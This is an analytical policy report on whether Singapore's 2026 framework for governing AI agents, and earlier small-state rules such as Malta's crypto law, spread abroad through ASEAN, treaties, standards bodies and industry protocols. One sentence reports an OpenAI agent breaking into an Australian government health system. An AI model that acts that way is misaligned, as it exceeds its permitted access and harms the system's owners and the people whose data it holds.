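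If MiCA borrowed an idea from Malta, it was most likely a test for classifying tokens. Malta had published a "Financial Instrument Test" to help decide whether ordinary securities law already covered a token. MiCA's Article 97 requires the EU's financial supervisors to produce a standardised test for classifying crypto-assets. The MFSA says it contributed its experience throughout the discussions on MiCA, so it may have suggested this. But nearly all national regulators had told the EU that they struggled to decide which tokens existing law covered, and a common test is an obvious remedy.

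Switzerland, another small state, influenced the EU from outside, as a competitor. The Commission warned that European finance could fall behind if other countries were first to remove the legal obstacles to blockchain-based securities, and it named Switzerland, which had just amended its laws. The EU later set up a pilot regime for trading such securities. The Swiss example was one argument among several, but it shows that a small country's rules can matter to a bloc that does not intend to copy them.

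### Malta as a gatekeeper

Malta gained more influence over crypto firms from the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) than it had from its own law. Under MiCA, a regulator in a country of just over half a million people can admit a company to the whole EU market. Malta's regulator, the MFSA, which had grown from 230 staff in 2018 to 550, authorised the exchange OKX within a month of MiCA taking full effect.

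In June 2025 Reuters cited a senior regulatory official who questioned how one of the EU's smallest countries could approve so many licences so quickly, according to CoinGeek's *EU regulatory review criticizes Malta MiCA licensing process*. Two months earlier the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national securities regulators, had begun reviewing how Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA, authorised an unnamed company. ESMA reported in July that the MFSA fully met expectations on staff and resources, largely met them on supervision, and only partially met them on authorisation. The MFSA had approved the company while important questions remained open about its business plan, conflicts of interest, computer security and money laundering. The MFSA promised to carry out ESMA's recommendations by the end of September.

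The review does not prove that Malta was lax in general, because ESMA examined only one authorisation and did not review any other country's regulator. Malta has also punished companies it let in. According to Cointelegraph's *Malta’s MiCA licensing comes under scrutiny from EU regulator* (2025), Malta's anti-money-laundering agency fined OKX's Maltese subsidiary $1.2 million in April 2025 for breaches dating back to 2023. Still, a small country that earns money from hosting an industry has a reason to approve applicants quickly, and customers in other countries bear part of the risk.

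Harneys' *European authorities advocate for a stronger MiCA framework* (2025) reports that the French, Austrian and Italian regulators asked in September 2025 for ESMA to supervise the largest crypto firms directly. Austria has only about nine million people, so support for the change was not limited to large members. That December, the European Commission proposed moving the supervision of crypto firms to ESMA. Other governments can change the law that Malta's role as gatekeeper depends on.

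### A treaty between three countries

In digital trade, small states have instead worked through a treaty. On 12 June 2020 Singapore, New Zealand and Chile signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA), which covers matters such as electronic invoices, digital identities and the movement of data between countries. Chile, with nearly 20 million people, is not a small state. The agreement has separate modules, partly so that other governments can reuse individual modules in their own treaties.

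In Article 8.2, the parties agree that they "shall endeavour" to promote frameworks for the trusted, safe and responsible use of AI, taking account of accepted principles such as transparency, fairness and explainability. They also recognise the benefits of making those frameworks internationally compatible. Singapore had published its general Model AI Governance Framework in 2019, so the article committed Singapore's partners to encouraging the kind of document it already had.

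The commitment is formally binding but requires very little. A government could meet it by publishing a two-page set of principles, and no company has to do anything. The article is broad enough to cover AI agents, although its drafters were not thinking of them. If Singapore asked Chile to adopt IMDA's advice on agents, Chile could choose the EU's approach instead and still say it was honouring the agreement.

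South Korea, with more than 50 million people, applied to join the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement in 2021 and became its fourth member in May 2024. China applied in November 2021, and the parties opened a working group on its application in August 2022, but agreeing on terms has taken years. Canada applied in 2022, and several smaller economies, including Costa Rica and Peru, have also asked to join.

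Singapore also put articles on AI governance into its digital agreements with Australia (2020), the United Kingdom (2022) and South Korea (2022). These articles follow DEPA's pattern with some changes. The British agreement, for example, adds references to risk-based regulation and industry-led standards. Because Singapore was a party to all three agreements, they show that it can persuade partners to accept its wording. An agreement between two other countries that used the text would be much better evidence that the idea had spread.

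In 2005 the same three countries and Brunei concluded a small Pacific trade agreement. The United States decided to join in 2008, and the much larger Trans-Pacific Partnership grew out of the talks. American negotiators obtained strict rules on patents, copyright and other matters. After President Trump withdrew in 2017, the eleven remaining governments kept the treaty but suspended 22 of its provisions, most of which the United States had wanted. Small states had started the agreement, but the United States did much to decide what it contained. If China joined DEPA, the other members might face similar pressure.

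### Three outcomes

| Outcome | Example | What went with it |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced by a bloc's law | Malta's licensing regime | Malta was a member, and differing national rules got in the way of the single market |
| Absorbed into a bloc's law | Perhaps Malta's classification test | Malta took part in the discussions, and the EU had the same problem to solve |
| Spread by treaty | DEPA's article on AI | The wording cost governments and firms almost nothing, and others could join |

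Gibraltar's law and what remains of Liechtenstein's don't belong in any of these rows. Both survived at home, where a bloc's law did not apply or left a gap, but survival alone should not count as influence.

Malta's experience is only a partial guide to Singapore's. The EU could abolish Malta's regime because Malta is a member state, and no bloc has that power over Singapore's framework for AI agents. But Singapore lacks the access to EU discussions that let Malta offer ideas. The crypto laws failed the five conditions for a Brussels effect most clearly on market size, and most crypto firms could easily leave.

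These cases can rule out simple theories, such as that being first is enough, but they can't show which conditions matter. Suppose what happens to a rule depends on four yes-or-no conditions: whether the country belongs to a bloc, whether the rule is binding, whether it costs firms much, and whether it is part of a treaty. These give 16 combinations, and the five schemes described here (Malta had two) can cover at most five. Malta's licensing law was binding, costly and subject to EU replacement, so that case alone can't show how a cheaper or voluntary rule would have fared.

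The sample is also biased, as in research on small states' campaigns, because Gibraltar, Malta and Liechtenstein are well known for advertising themselves to the crypto industry. DEPA's outcome is provisional because members that want different rules have not yet had a dispute over its AI article.

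## Where Singapore's AI guidance has been taken up abroad

Singapore's framework for AI agents is ten months old, so few governments have had time to study it, consult firms and publish their own version. Singapore's general AI guidance dates from 2019 and has spread further, mostly through the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), a group of eleven countries with almost 700 million people. The table shows the main cases, graded on the five levels of adoption.

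| Singapore's work | Taken up by | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| General AI framework (2019, revised 2020) | ASEAN's guide of 2024 | Copied, with regional additions |
| Generative AI framework (2024) | ASEAN's expanded guide of 2025 | Structure partly copied |
| Agent framework (2026) | ASEAN | No ASEAN text on agents by July 2026 |
| Agent framework (2026) | Hong Kong's regulators | Similar aims, but no borrowing shown |
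| Agent framework (2026) | A security company selling in five countries | Cited |
| AI Verify, a testing framework for AI in general | NIST's and ISO's frameworks | Matched requirement by requirement, which is not adoption |

### The ASEAN Guide

In February 2024 ASEAN (2024) published its *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, which gives voluntary advice to organisations that build or use AI and leaves generative AI for later. Its guidance for companies covers internal governance, the level of human involvement in decisions, operations management, and communication with stakeholders. Singapore's 2020 framework has the same four parts in the same order, with identical headings and several identical passages under them.

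| Subject | Singapore, 2020 | ASEAN, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Where to start | "Having clarity on the objective of using AI is a key first step" | Identical |
| A typical business aim | "introducing new product features to increase consumer choice" | Identical |
| When a person can't approve each decision | "unfeasible in high-speed financial trading" | Identical except for a hyphen |
| Harm that appears only with mass use | Stock recommendations that cause "herding behaviour" | Same example, reworded |
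| How closely people should supervise | Three kinds of supervision, chosen by the severity and probability of harm | The same three kinds, with three risk levels added |

Some of the changes suit the region. ASEAN tells companies to allow for different local values and levels of digital maturity, and accepts that a central AI committee may be too much for a small firm. It adds a warning about automation bias and recommendations to governments on skills, research and start-ups. National Law Review notes that even the risk assessment template came from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), which is part of IMDA.

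The ASEAN document is the clearest textual evidence that Singapore's AI guidance has spread, but Singapore led the drafting, according to IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)*. IMDA therefore put its own text into the document, and the other governments agreed to it. Their agreement is some evidence of uptake, since ASEAN works by consensus. It is weaker evidence than Brunei's sandbox guidelines, though, because Brunei's central bank chose the Singaporean text independently.

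ASEAN encourages national authorities to refer to the Guide when they make policy, but the Guide is not binding.

### The EU's campaign in Asia

While ASEAN was drafting the Guide in 2023, the EU was trying to win Asian governments over to its proposed AI Act. European officials held talks with at least ten countries, including India, Japan, South Korea, the Philippines and Singapore, according to BusinessWorld's *EU's AI lobbying blitz gets lukewarm response in Asian countries*. They wanted rules requiring technology firms to disclose copyrighted and AI-generated content. Many governments, including Singapore's, preferred to "wait and see", as the South China Morning Post's *EU wants AI Act to be global benchmark* put it.

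That October Reuters obtained the confidential draft of the Guide. It was voluntary and, unlike the EU's proposal, had no category of unacceptable risk. In Reuters' *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions*, senior officials from three ASEAN countries said the EU was regulating too quickly, before anyone fully understood the technology's harms and benefits.

This was a victory for Singapore over Brussels only in a narrow sense. ASEAN has no power to make laws, so its members were choosing between voluntary texts, while the EU was asking each of them for a much larger commitment. ASEAN also lists the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, which are voluntary too, among the documents it consulted. Vietnam, an ASEAN member, has since passed an AI law that is closer to the EU's approach than to IMDA's.

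American guidance may also have influenced the draft. An IBM executive told Reuters that it aligned closely with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary American guidance. If the draft can repeat Singapore's sentences and still please a company because it resembles American guidance, a firm that follows it is probably doing what it would have done anyway.

### ASEAN and agents in 2026

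ASEAN moved faster on generative AI. Singapore finished its framework in May 2024, and ASEAN had an expanded guide ready the following January. The guide's policy recommendations begin with accountability, data, trusted development and deployment, incident reporting, and testing and assurance (ASEAN, 2025). Singapore's framework begins with the same five subjects in the same order. One of the guide's four case studies is Project Moonshot, a testing tool from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation.

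ASEAN has not yet taken up Singapore's agent framework. In a speech in Shanghai on 18 July 2026, its secretary-general listed the organisation's AI instruments, and none of them was about agents (Kao (2026), in *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*). Much of the reason is timing. ASEAN launched both of its guides at the annual meeting of its digital ministers. The 2026 meeting ended in Hanoi on 16 January, six days before Singapore published its agent framework, so the ministers could hardly have endorsed it. ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026) gives the lead on harmonising AI policy to the working group that IMDA chairs, but does not mention agents.

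The ministers next meet in Brunei in January 2027, and Singapore chairs ASEAN throughout that year. AsiaOne reports that Singapore intends to use the position to promote international standards and common testing tools for agents. In June Josephine Teo promised investment in shared governance toolkits and closer alignment of AI governance across the region (Baharudin (2026), in *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption*). Singapore is also discussing a voluntary "nutrition label" for AI apps with its neighbours (Goh (2026), in *Singapore taking first steps on 'nutrition label' for AI apps*). If Singapore can't get ASEAN to adopt a text on agents in 2027, when it leads both ASEAN and the working group, it is unlikely to do so later.

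Even a successful text would probably stay near the shallow end of the scale. In ASEAN's *Joint Media Statement* (2026), the ministers describe the advice from one AI project as "adaptable guidance rather than prescriptive frameworks", from which each country can pick what suits it. ASEAN members have, however, signed a binding agreement that covers AI, the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, in Manila on 14 November. *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026) reports that it sets common rules on digital trade, payments, data flows and AI, and should take effect in early 2027, but that members will move at different speeds. Kao described its AI provisions as cooperation, which suggests they are about as demanding as the AI article in Singapore's treaty with Chile and New Zealand.

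Singapore also has competition inside ASEAN. Malaysia will host the secretariat of the new ASEAN AI Safety Network in Kuala Lumpur, according to Twentytwo13's *Asean Digital Ministers' Meeting welcomes adoption of Asean Digital Masterplan 2030*. ASEAN has separate digital work plans for 2026 with China, the United States, the EU, Japan and others, and most of the plans include AI. In the Shanghai speech, Kao called for closer coordination with China on standards and safety norms. A Chinese technical standard for agents could therefore reach ASEAN through the same meetings as an idea from IMDA.

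Singapore has regular contact with the officials who will write the national rules. The working group met there in June and September 2025, and the September meeting ran alongside a course on AI policy run with Google and a local university. An official who took that course may borrow from IMDA years later without citing it, so a search for citations would miss the connection.

### Hong Kong

Hong Kong is the obvious place to look for early borrowing from Singapore on agents, because its regulators compete with Singapore's for the same banks and have been unusually active. On 25 August its privacy regulator published guidance on protecting personal data when using agents (PCPD, *Privacy Commissioner's Office (1) Follows up on Three Cases*, 2026). The securities regulator is preparing principles for agents that keep people accountable throughout a workflow (Srinivasan, *SFC to issue new guidance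 for agentic AI on rising tech adoption*, 2026). According to Lai's *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI* (2026), the industry in November welcomed a paper from the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which supervises banks, but smaller banks may struggle with its expectations on governing AI models.

All of this resembles IMDA's advice, but the only documented outside influence is the mainland guide that the privacy regulator's safety checklist draws on. People in Hong Kong do know about the Singapore framework, and the University of Hong Kong's data protection office compared it with China's policy within a week of that policy's release. However, almost any regulator would start by asking that a person be accountable for an agent, so the similarity could have arisen independently (Galton's problem again). A matching sentence or an unusual shared detail, of the kind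 that shows the ASEAN Guide drew on Singapore's guidance, would be much better evidence of influence.

Which regulators act in Hong Kong may matter more than which sources they draw on. If the Monetary Authority starts checking banks against its paper during inspections, Hong Kong will have enforceable expectations for agents in banking, possibly before Singapore does.

### Other governments

From the start, Singapore wanted other governments to help write its guidance on agent security. In October 2025, three months before the framework appeared, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency asked for comments on an addendum about securing agents. Roy Choudhury (2025) reports in *Agentic AI, quantum represent extraordinary moment in tech, says Singapore's Digital Minister* that Teo invited foreign governments to "help shape a global reference for securing agentic AI". A British official at the same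 event called for standard codes developed through international collaboration.

Seven months later, however, Britain issued joint guidance on agent security with the United States and three other security partners, without Singapore. The five governments may well have read Singapore's addendum, and the two texts may well agree, but a government looking for an international reference on agent security now has one backed by the United States.

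The evidence from ASEAN and Hong Kong doesn't show whether Japan, South Korea, Malaysia or the Gulf states cite, copy or ignore Singapore's guidance on agents. Finding out would require comparing their texts with Singapore's line by line, as with the ASEAN Guide, and then checking which came first.

Singapore also reaches the smallest countries through the Forum of Small States, which has more than 100 members. In September 2024, Singapore and Rwanda launched the *AI Playbook for Small States*, which collects members' practical experience of building and governing AI. The playbook came out before the agent framework. Many members have only a handful of officials who work on digital policy, so they have the most to gain from copying other countries' rules. They are also the least likely to enforce those rules, and some have few firms that use agents.

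### One country, one vote

International standards bodies look like the best forum for a small state. At ISO, each country has one national member with one vote. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. In a committee where 40 countries vote, 27 have to approve and 11 can block. Singapore, like China, would have 2.5% of the votes, which is about five times Singapore's share of the world economy.

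The rule favors the EU even more, since each of its 27 members has a national body. If 20 of those bodies sat on that committee and voted the same way, they could block any draft and would need only seven more votes to pass one. They often disagree, but Singapore has no comparable bloc. ASEAN's eleven members would have barely enough votes to block a draft if all of them joined the committee and voted together, and several have little reason to send anyone.

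By the time a draft reaches a vote, the experts in the working group have settled most of its content. Influence therefore depends on who takes part in the drafting, which commonly takes about three years. If an expert spends one day a week on each standard, covering ten standards would take about two people full time. Singapore can easily staff all ten, and Brunei could probably staff one or two. A large American software company can go further, because its employees in different countries can sit in several national delegations.

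Singapore's official position fits this kind of forum. Tan Kiat How said in September that countries need not regulate AI in the same way, as long as they share "enough common ground" on matters such as evaluation, safeguards and incident reporting (Lee (2026), in *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*).

### Crosswalks

An easier way to connect two frameworks is a crosswalk, a table that matches the requirements of one to those of the other so that work done for one counts towards the other. In October 2023, IMDA and NIST published a crosswalk between AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework for AI in general, and NIST's risk framework. IMDA has since matched AI Verify to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for how an organisation manages its AI. Neither crosswalk covers Singapore's agent framework, and the ISO standard contains nothing specific to agents.

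If someone drew up a crosswalk for agents, one row might pair IMDA's advice that a person should approve high-stakes actions with NIST's recommendation that organisations define, assess and document their processes for human oversight. The retailer, whose staff approve every refund above $50 that Agent A proposes, could count that towards both. A rival that had followed NIST by documenting a process in which nobody reviews refunds below $5,000 could tick the same row and tell a Singaporean customer that it was aligned with IMDA. The row would match the two principles accurately but hide a hundredfold difference between the companies' refund thresholds.

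Crosswalks are hard to count as evidence of Singapore's influence. They help Singapore because firms that already use American or ISO frameworks can deal with it at little extra cost, but they also mean that those firms need nothing from Singapore that they don't already have. Neither NIST nor ISO changed a requirement because of the crosswalks.

### Joint tests and accredited testers

Singapore has had more influence on how governments test agents. In 2025 a network of national AI safety institutes and similar public bodies ran its third joint AI testing exercise, which covered agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the European Commission also took part. The teams ran a shared set of tasks in English and several other languages. They examined the steps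 an agent took as well as its result, as IMDA's testing kit now does.

None of those governments adopted a rule, so the exercise doesn't count at any of the five levels. It may still matter more than a citation, because regulators tend to require what they know how to measure, and Singapore helped work out the measurements before most countries had any policy on agents. The same caution applies as with the framework, though, since Singapore's testers also learned from the others.

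The five AI testing firms accredited in Singapore in October can sell their services anywhere, but their accreditation has no automatic effect abroad. Testing laboratories in other fields have a route to foreign recognition because national accreditation bodies have agreed to accept one another's work. Singapore's member of that arrangement is the Singapore Accreditation Council, but the AI Verify Foundation runs the scheme for AI testers. A regulator in Jakarta would have to decide for itself whether to trust a report from Knovel or Resaro on an agent used there, as each regulator did with applicants in the cross-border sandbox trials.

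Foreign customers could give Singapore's accreditation scheme an effect long before foreign regulators do, because private buyers don't need a government's agreement. A bank in Thailand that asks its software supplier for a test report, for example, may accept one from a firm accredited in Singapore.

### What firms do abroad

FutureCIO's *ASEAN leaders convene to operationalise Singapore's new Model AI Governance Framework* (2026) is weaker evidence of rapid uptake than its headline suggests. The article, published on the trade news site in February, covers a company's programme, not a meeting of heads of government. Armor, a security company and Microsoft partner, had announced that it would help businesses in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines follow the framework. The article also refers to the framework's "new requirements", although the framework has none.

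Armor is citing the framework to sell a product, which is one way the framework spreads. A Thai company that buys the product may end up with better controls on its agents and a vague awareness of Singapore's role. But Armor sells those controls regardless of the framework, which its chief executive said recognises what the company had been telling clients. A count of adoptions based on headlines would have listed five governments here instead of one vendor.

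With multinationals, too, it is unclear whether company practice or Singapore's guidance came first. The PDPC issued the 2020 framework with a collection of cases in which local and international organisations had "implemented or aligned" their practices with it (PDPC, *Second Edition of Model AI Governance Framework Now Available*, 2020). The framework itself includes Mastercard, which scores each proposed use of AI for risk and sends high-risk ones to a council that includes its chief data, privacy and information security officers. Low-risk projects go ahead without review. Mastercard operates in more than 210 countries and territories, so this process probably affects people in nearly all of them. PDPC's account does not suggest that Mastercard created the process because of Singapore.

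The 2026 framework's case studies from Google, Tencent and MSD have the same limitation. They show only that large companies are willing to appear alongside IMDA's advice. Better evidence would be a company changing an agent's permissions in its Jakarta or Frankfurt office and citing the Singapore framework as the reason. Few companies would have reason to announce this, so some influence of this kind may go unreported.

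### Protocols written by companies

Companies also write rules for agents, in the form of protocols. In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, which is designed to let a shop and a payment company check that a person authorised an agent's purchase, for example of running shoes for less than $100.

1. The customer signs a digital instruction that records what the agent may buy and the price limit.
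2. The agent finds a pair for $85, and the retailer signs a statement of the item and the price.
3. If the customer is present, they approve that exact basket with a second signature. If not, the agent can go ahead only within the first instruction.
4. The signed records accompany the payment, so the parties can later establish who authorised what.

The result is a spending limit, human approval and a traceable record, all of which IMDA recommends. A shop can ignore IMDA's advice with no noticeable effect, but it loses sales if its customers' agents use the protocol and it can't handle the signatures. The protocol works the same way in Texas as in Singapore and requires no new legislation.

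Visa, Mastercard and OpenAI have published payment methods for agents as well, so companies may produce rival standards just as the blocs might. Each has an interest in a method that favours its own network. Governments have no vote in most of the bodies where companies settle these standards. Anthropic has handed its MCP protocol, and Google its A2A protocol, to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that companies fund. Internet standards come mainly from the Internet Engineering Task Force, where engineers take part as individuals. Neither body has the one-country-one-vote rule that helps Singapore at ISO.

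Singapore has responded by bringing the companies together. According to Lee, Ant International, Mastercard and Visa are working with MAS on common ways to identify and trust agents across their separate networks. IMDA's domain-name project similarly brings in internet companies. Jasmin Lau told parliament that the government wants agents to work across platforms without creating "walled gardens".

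MAS can help here regardless of the size of Singapore's consumer market. It licenses payment firms from both the Chinese and the American side of the industry, and none of them would be comfortable adopting a method that a rival controlled. If they agree on a common method under MAS's supervision, they will have good reason to use it in other countries, since it is meant to work across networks. Singapore would then have shaped practice abroad through a text that IMDA didn't write and that may never mention the framework.

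## The arguments for spread and for stall

Singapore's framework for AI agents has had little visible uptake abroad in ten months, which fits two opposite forecasts. One is that governments and firms will gradually build on Singapore's text because it answers questions that others have left open. The other is that they will cite it until a regulatory bloc issues rules they have to follow. Several writers have published parts of each argument.

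### The argument for spread

The closest published version of the argument is GovInsider's *Singapore solved the AI governance paralysis. Here's how*, which recommends that small and developing countries follow Singapore's approach. The full argument has four premises.

1. The large regimes leave practical questions about agents open.

The AI Act requires that a person can oversee a hiring agent, but it doesn't specify which of the agent's steps that person should check. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a comparison of legal frameworks, argues more broadly that the law lags behind the way agents work. Lawmakers can answer that they deliberately leave such details to standards bodies, and the Chinese authorities have already begun filling in theirs. But a standard that arrives in 2029 can't help a retailer choose an agent's refund limit this month. For now, the rules do lack this detail, at least for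 firms that deploy agents outside China.

2. Governments and firms in a hurry use whatever text is at hand.

ASEAN reused Singapore's wording, and law firms have passed the framework on to companies. Mayer Brown (2026), for example, summarises its four parts as steps for organisations, including ways to take a malfunctioning agent offline. However, the GovInsider article concedes that the framework assumes continuous monitoring, which most governments can't provide. It proposes designing agents that need less monitoring, with fewer powers, more human approval and a way to undo mistakes. This is sensible for a government's own agents, but it won't help a ministry with five officials working on digital policy supervise private banks' agents.

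Ready-made text is also easier to get now. An official can ask a language model to combine the American, Chinese and Singaporean documents into a national framework in an afternoon. Singapore's advice would probably survive because it is so detailed, but nobody could tell how much of the framework came from Singapore.

3. Singapore's text is free, detailed, politically neutral and revised with industry.

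MDDI called the framework a "living document" at its launch and invited feedback and case studies. Frequent revision keeps the text current but inconveniences anyone who copies it. A country that adopted the January version would already be two updates behind.

Neutrality helps with governments that don't want to choose between Washington, Brussels and Beijing, but matters less to those that already have a natural partner, as Hong Kong's privacy regulator did. Industry's role also has a drawback. In *AI Governance in Singapore*, a study for the Dutch government, Verstappen (2025) reports a common criticism of collaborative rule-making, that companies get the most influence although they have the least interest in regulation. A government that adapts the text can add what companies left out, but one that adopts it to save time probably won't.

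4. Early texts set the vocabulary of later ones.

There is some evidence that IMDA's categories are spreading among researchers, since *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) and *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) both describe Singapore's approach through its four parts. Much of the vocabulary didn't originate in Singapore, though. "Least privilege" comes from computer security, so a later text could use the term without having taken it from IMDA.

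Early terms can also stay in use after they stop being useful. IMDA's 2020 general framework dealt with autonomy mainly through "human-out-of-the-loop" systems, in which the AI has "full control". *Mind The Gap* argues that this framing draws regulators' attention to the model's behaviour and away from the prompts, limits and permissions that developers set. IMDA's 2026 framework focuses on those permissions, but ASEAN's guide still contains the older terms.

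Even if all four premises are true, they only explain why a government would cite, copy or adapt the framework, not why it would make the rules binding or enforce them.

### The argument for stall

Bradford and Drezner supply most of the theory behind this argument, although neither was writing about agents. Verstappen adds that Singapore can update its guidance quickly but can't enforce it, whereas EU law is enforceable but may fall behind the technology.

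1. Firms build to the strictest large market.

Many controls on agents are settings that a firm can change by country, so a strict rule on refund limits in one market need not affect the others. This is a good objection to the Brussels effect, but it doesn't help Singapore, because a firm that follows local rules everywhere will follow Singapore's only in Singapore. Singapore has more room to influence firms where no large market has a strict rule. For example, no bloc limits what Agent A, the retailer's refund agent, can pay out. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* reports the scholar Saloustrou's more optimistic view that the AI Act can serve as a "proof of concept" for governing agents.

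2. Only blocs can punish.

This is false if taken literally. Singapore's data protection law allows fines of up to S$1 million, or 10% of local turnover for larger firms. But the supplier in the earlier example, with $1 billion in worldwide sales and $5 million in Singapore, could be fined $30 million for breaching the AI Act's disclosure rules, while its maximum fine under Singapore's data protection law is less than $1 million.

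Medium-sized countries outside the regulatory blocs may still win some cooperation. After an OpenAI agent broke into a government health system in Australia, a country of about 28 million people, the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). However, reporting is a light duty and OpenAI had just apologised for the incident, so its offer is weak evidence that it would accept heavier duties.

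3. A voluntary text costs as little to ignore as to adopt.

Businesses care about the difference between guidance and law. When Singapore's Cyber Security Agency consulted on its advice about securing agents, the American chamber of commerce in Singapore, which represents nearly 650 companies, welcomed the confirmation that the advice was not mandatory (AmChamSG, 2026).

For a firm, ignoring the framework is cheaper than following it, since approvals take staff time. But ignoring it may become expensive later. If Agent A paid a fraudster thousands of times, the retailer would have to explain to its insurer, and perhaps to a court, why it had not set the limits that a free official guide recommended. No court has yet treated the framework as a test of reasonable care, so this is still a prediction. Binding rules also have a weakness, since, as Verstappen points out, imposing a rule from above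 doesn't guarantee that organisations will take it to heart.

4. When a bloc issues its own rules for agents, others will switch to them.

Malta lost its crypto licensing law this way, but only because it was an EU member. Outside a bloc, a government can keep Singapore's text and publish a crosswalk to the bloc's rules. The premise is also stronger if there is only one bloc to switch to. When three blocs have rival approaches, a government that trades with all of them may have more reason to keep a neutral text. Supporters of the stall argument can point to Britain, which issued its guidance on agents with the United States and not with Singapore. Switching seems most likely when a country moves from guidance to law, because it then needs definitions, penalties and inspectors, which Singapore's framework doesn't provide.

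There is a strong case in the stall argument that firms won't obey Singapore, but the blocs, or firms obeying the blocs, could still use Singapore's ideas.

### A manual beneath the law

A third position combines the two arguments, holding that blocs write the binding duties and firms use a small state's guidance to work out how to meet them. Verstappen's study gives this some support, concluding that top-down rules need "bottom-up elements" when organisations put them into practice. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) distinguishes governance that relies on the companies providing the most advanced models from governance that relies on the organisations deploying agents and controlling their actions, and places Singapore much closer to the second. The EU's duties on model makers and Singapore's advice to deployers could therefore complement each other.

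The table shows how this might work for Agent B, the retailer's hiring agent.

| Duty under the AI Act | What the Act leaves open | What IMDA advises |
|---|---|---|
| A person can oversee and stop the system | Which steps to check | Approve anything irreversible, which here means the rejection emails |
| Overseers stay aware of automation bias | How to notice it | Track how often they refuse a proposal and how long they take |
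| The system logs events automatically | Who answers for each event | Give the agent its own identity, linked to a person or department |
| Risk management continues throughout the system's life | When to test again | After any significant change, including a new version of the model |
| Training data meets quality standards | How to check it for bias | Little, since the framework is mainly for deployers |

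European standards bodies are the main threat to this position. They are writing standards for the Act, and a provider that follows one the Commission has recognised will be legally presumed to comply. The Singapore framework can't offer that. Once a European standard explains how to detect automation bias, a cautious provider will follow it even if IMDA's explanation is clearer.

The position also doesn't fit Agent A well. IMDA's advice on payments and permissions is most useful for an agent like this, but the AI Act imposes almost no duties on such an agent that a manual could explain. The Singapore framework could instead serve as a manual for more general laws. For example, the EU's data protection law requires "appropriate" security for personal data, and a retailer could use the framework to show that its controls were appropriate.

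If the third position is right, its effects should be visible by about 2029. Suppliers of hiring agents would cite Singapore's framework in their compliance documents, auditors would take questions from it, or a European regulator would accept it as evidence of good practice. If suppliers, auditors and regulators all instead use European standards, American guidance and instructions from software suppliers, the position is wrong.

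### Similar EU guidelines in 2028

Singapore's government would probably claim influence if the European Commission issued four-part guidelines on agents in 2028 that covered limiting risks in advance, human accountability, technical controls and informing users.

The resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any sensible text on agents would cover these subjects. Suppose, before seeing the guidelines, there was a 30% chance that the drafters would rely on Singapore's framework. If they did, the chance of such a close resemblance is 60%, and if they didn't, it is 30%. These figures are invented. The probability that they relied on it is then:

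0.3 × 0.6 ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 46%

The guidelines might also share a detail with IMDA's text, such as the same unusual example. If that detail had a 20% chance of appearing with borrowing and a 1% chance without it, finding it would raise the probability of borrowing to about 94%. That one detail would be stronger evidence than the whole four-part structure.

Agent identity shows how easily governments can reach similar positions on their own. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that governance frameworks increasingly treat it as a basic requirement. Its examples are Singapore's framework, a paper from an American cybersecurity centre and two planned Chinese standards, Agent Identity Code and Agent Identity Management. The American paper appeared within weeks of Singapore's framework, so there was little time to copy it. All three governments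 faced the same problem with login systems designed for people.

The Commission would also have its own reasons to cover these subjects, since the AI Act already deals with oversight, logging and disclosure. Unless the Commission's text cited Singapore's framework or shared some unusual feature with it, coincidence would be the better explanation for the overlap. Even if borrowing were proved, Singapore might only have supplied the wording for advice that the Commission would have given anyway.

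### One set of controls worldwide

If the retailer runs both agents with the same controls in every country, and those controls satisfy both the AI Act and the Singapore framework, both governments could claim the credit. One way to test these claims is to ask what the retailer would change if either text were removed.

| Control | Without the AI Act | Without the Singapore framework | Likeliest origin |
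|---|---|---|---|
| Agent B logs every decision | The retailer might log less | No change | EU |
| A person reviews each rejection | The retailer might review only a sample | No change | EU |
| Managers track how often reviewers disagree with Agent B | Less needed, as there are fewer reviews | The retailer might use another method | EU for the duty, perhaps Singapore for the method |
| Agent A has a refund limit | No change | No change | Ordinary fraud control |

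The test fails when either text alone would have led the retailer to label its chat window. Removing just one changes nothing, which wrongly suggests that neither mattered. It is then better to look at who approved the spending and why. Budget requests usually name the law that makes the expense necessary, which here would probably be the EU's, because the EU can fine the retailer and IMDA can't. Emails between engineers would be a better place to look for Singapore's influence, because they record where the team found its method.

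If the retailer simply kept its software supplier's default settings, neither government may deserve much credit.

### A binding framework in Singapore

Singapore might make its framework compulsory. AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026) reports that the minister raised the idea in September. Progress is likely to be gradual, though. *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (Tan, 2026), a Business Times report on the October debate, says that MAS has issued guidelines on AI risk and plans to ask the financial sector in 2027 what further guidance on agents would be useful.

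The supplier in the earlier example earns $1 million a year in Singapore. If compulsory approvals and logs cost it about $9 million, the lowest figure in that example, it would have to leave or cut features. It could, for instance, sell Singaporean customers a reduced agent that only drafts refunds and bookings for an employee to carry out. If this lost it 40% of its sales there and cost $100,000 a year to maintain, it would still earn $500,000 a year.

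| Supplier's choice | Yearly profit in Singapore if no other market requires the controls | If a large market already requires them |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | About −$8 million | $950,000 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 |
| Cut features | $500,000 | $500,000 |

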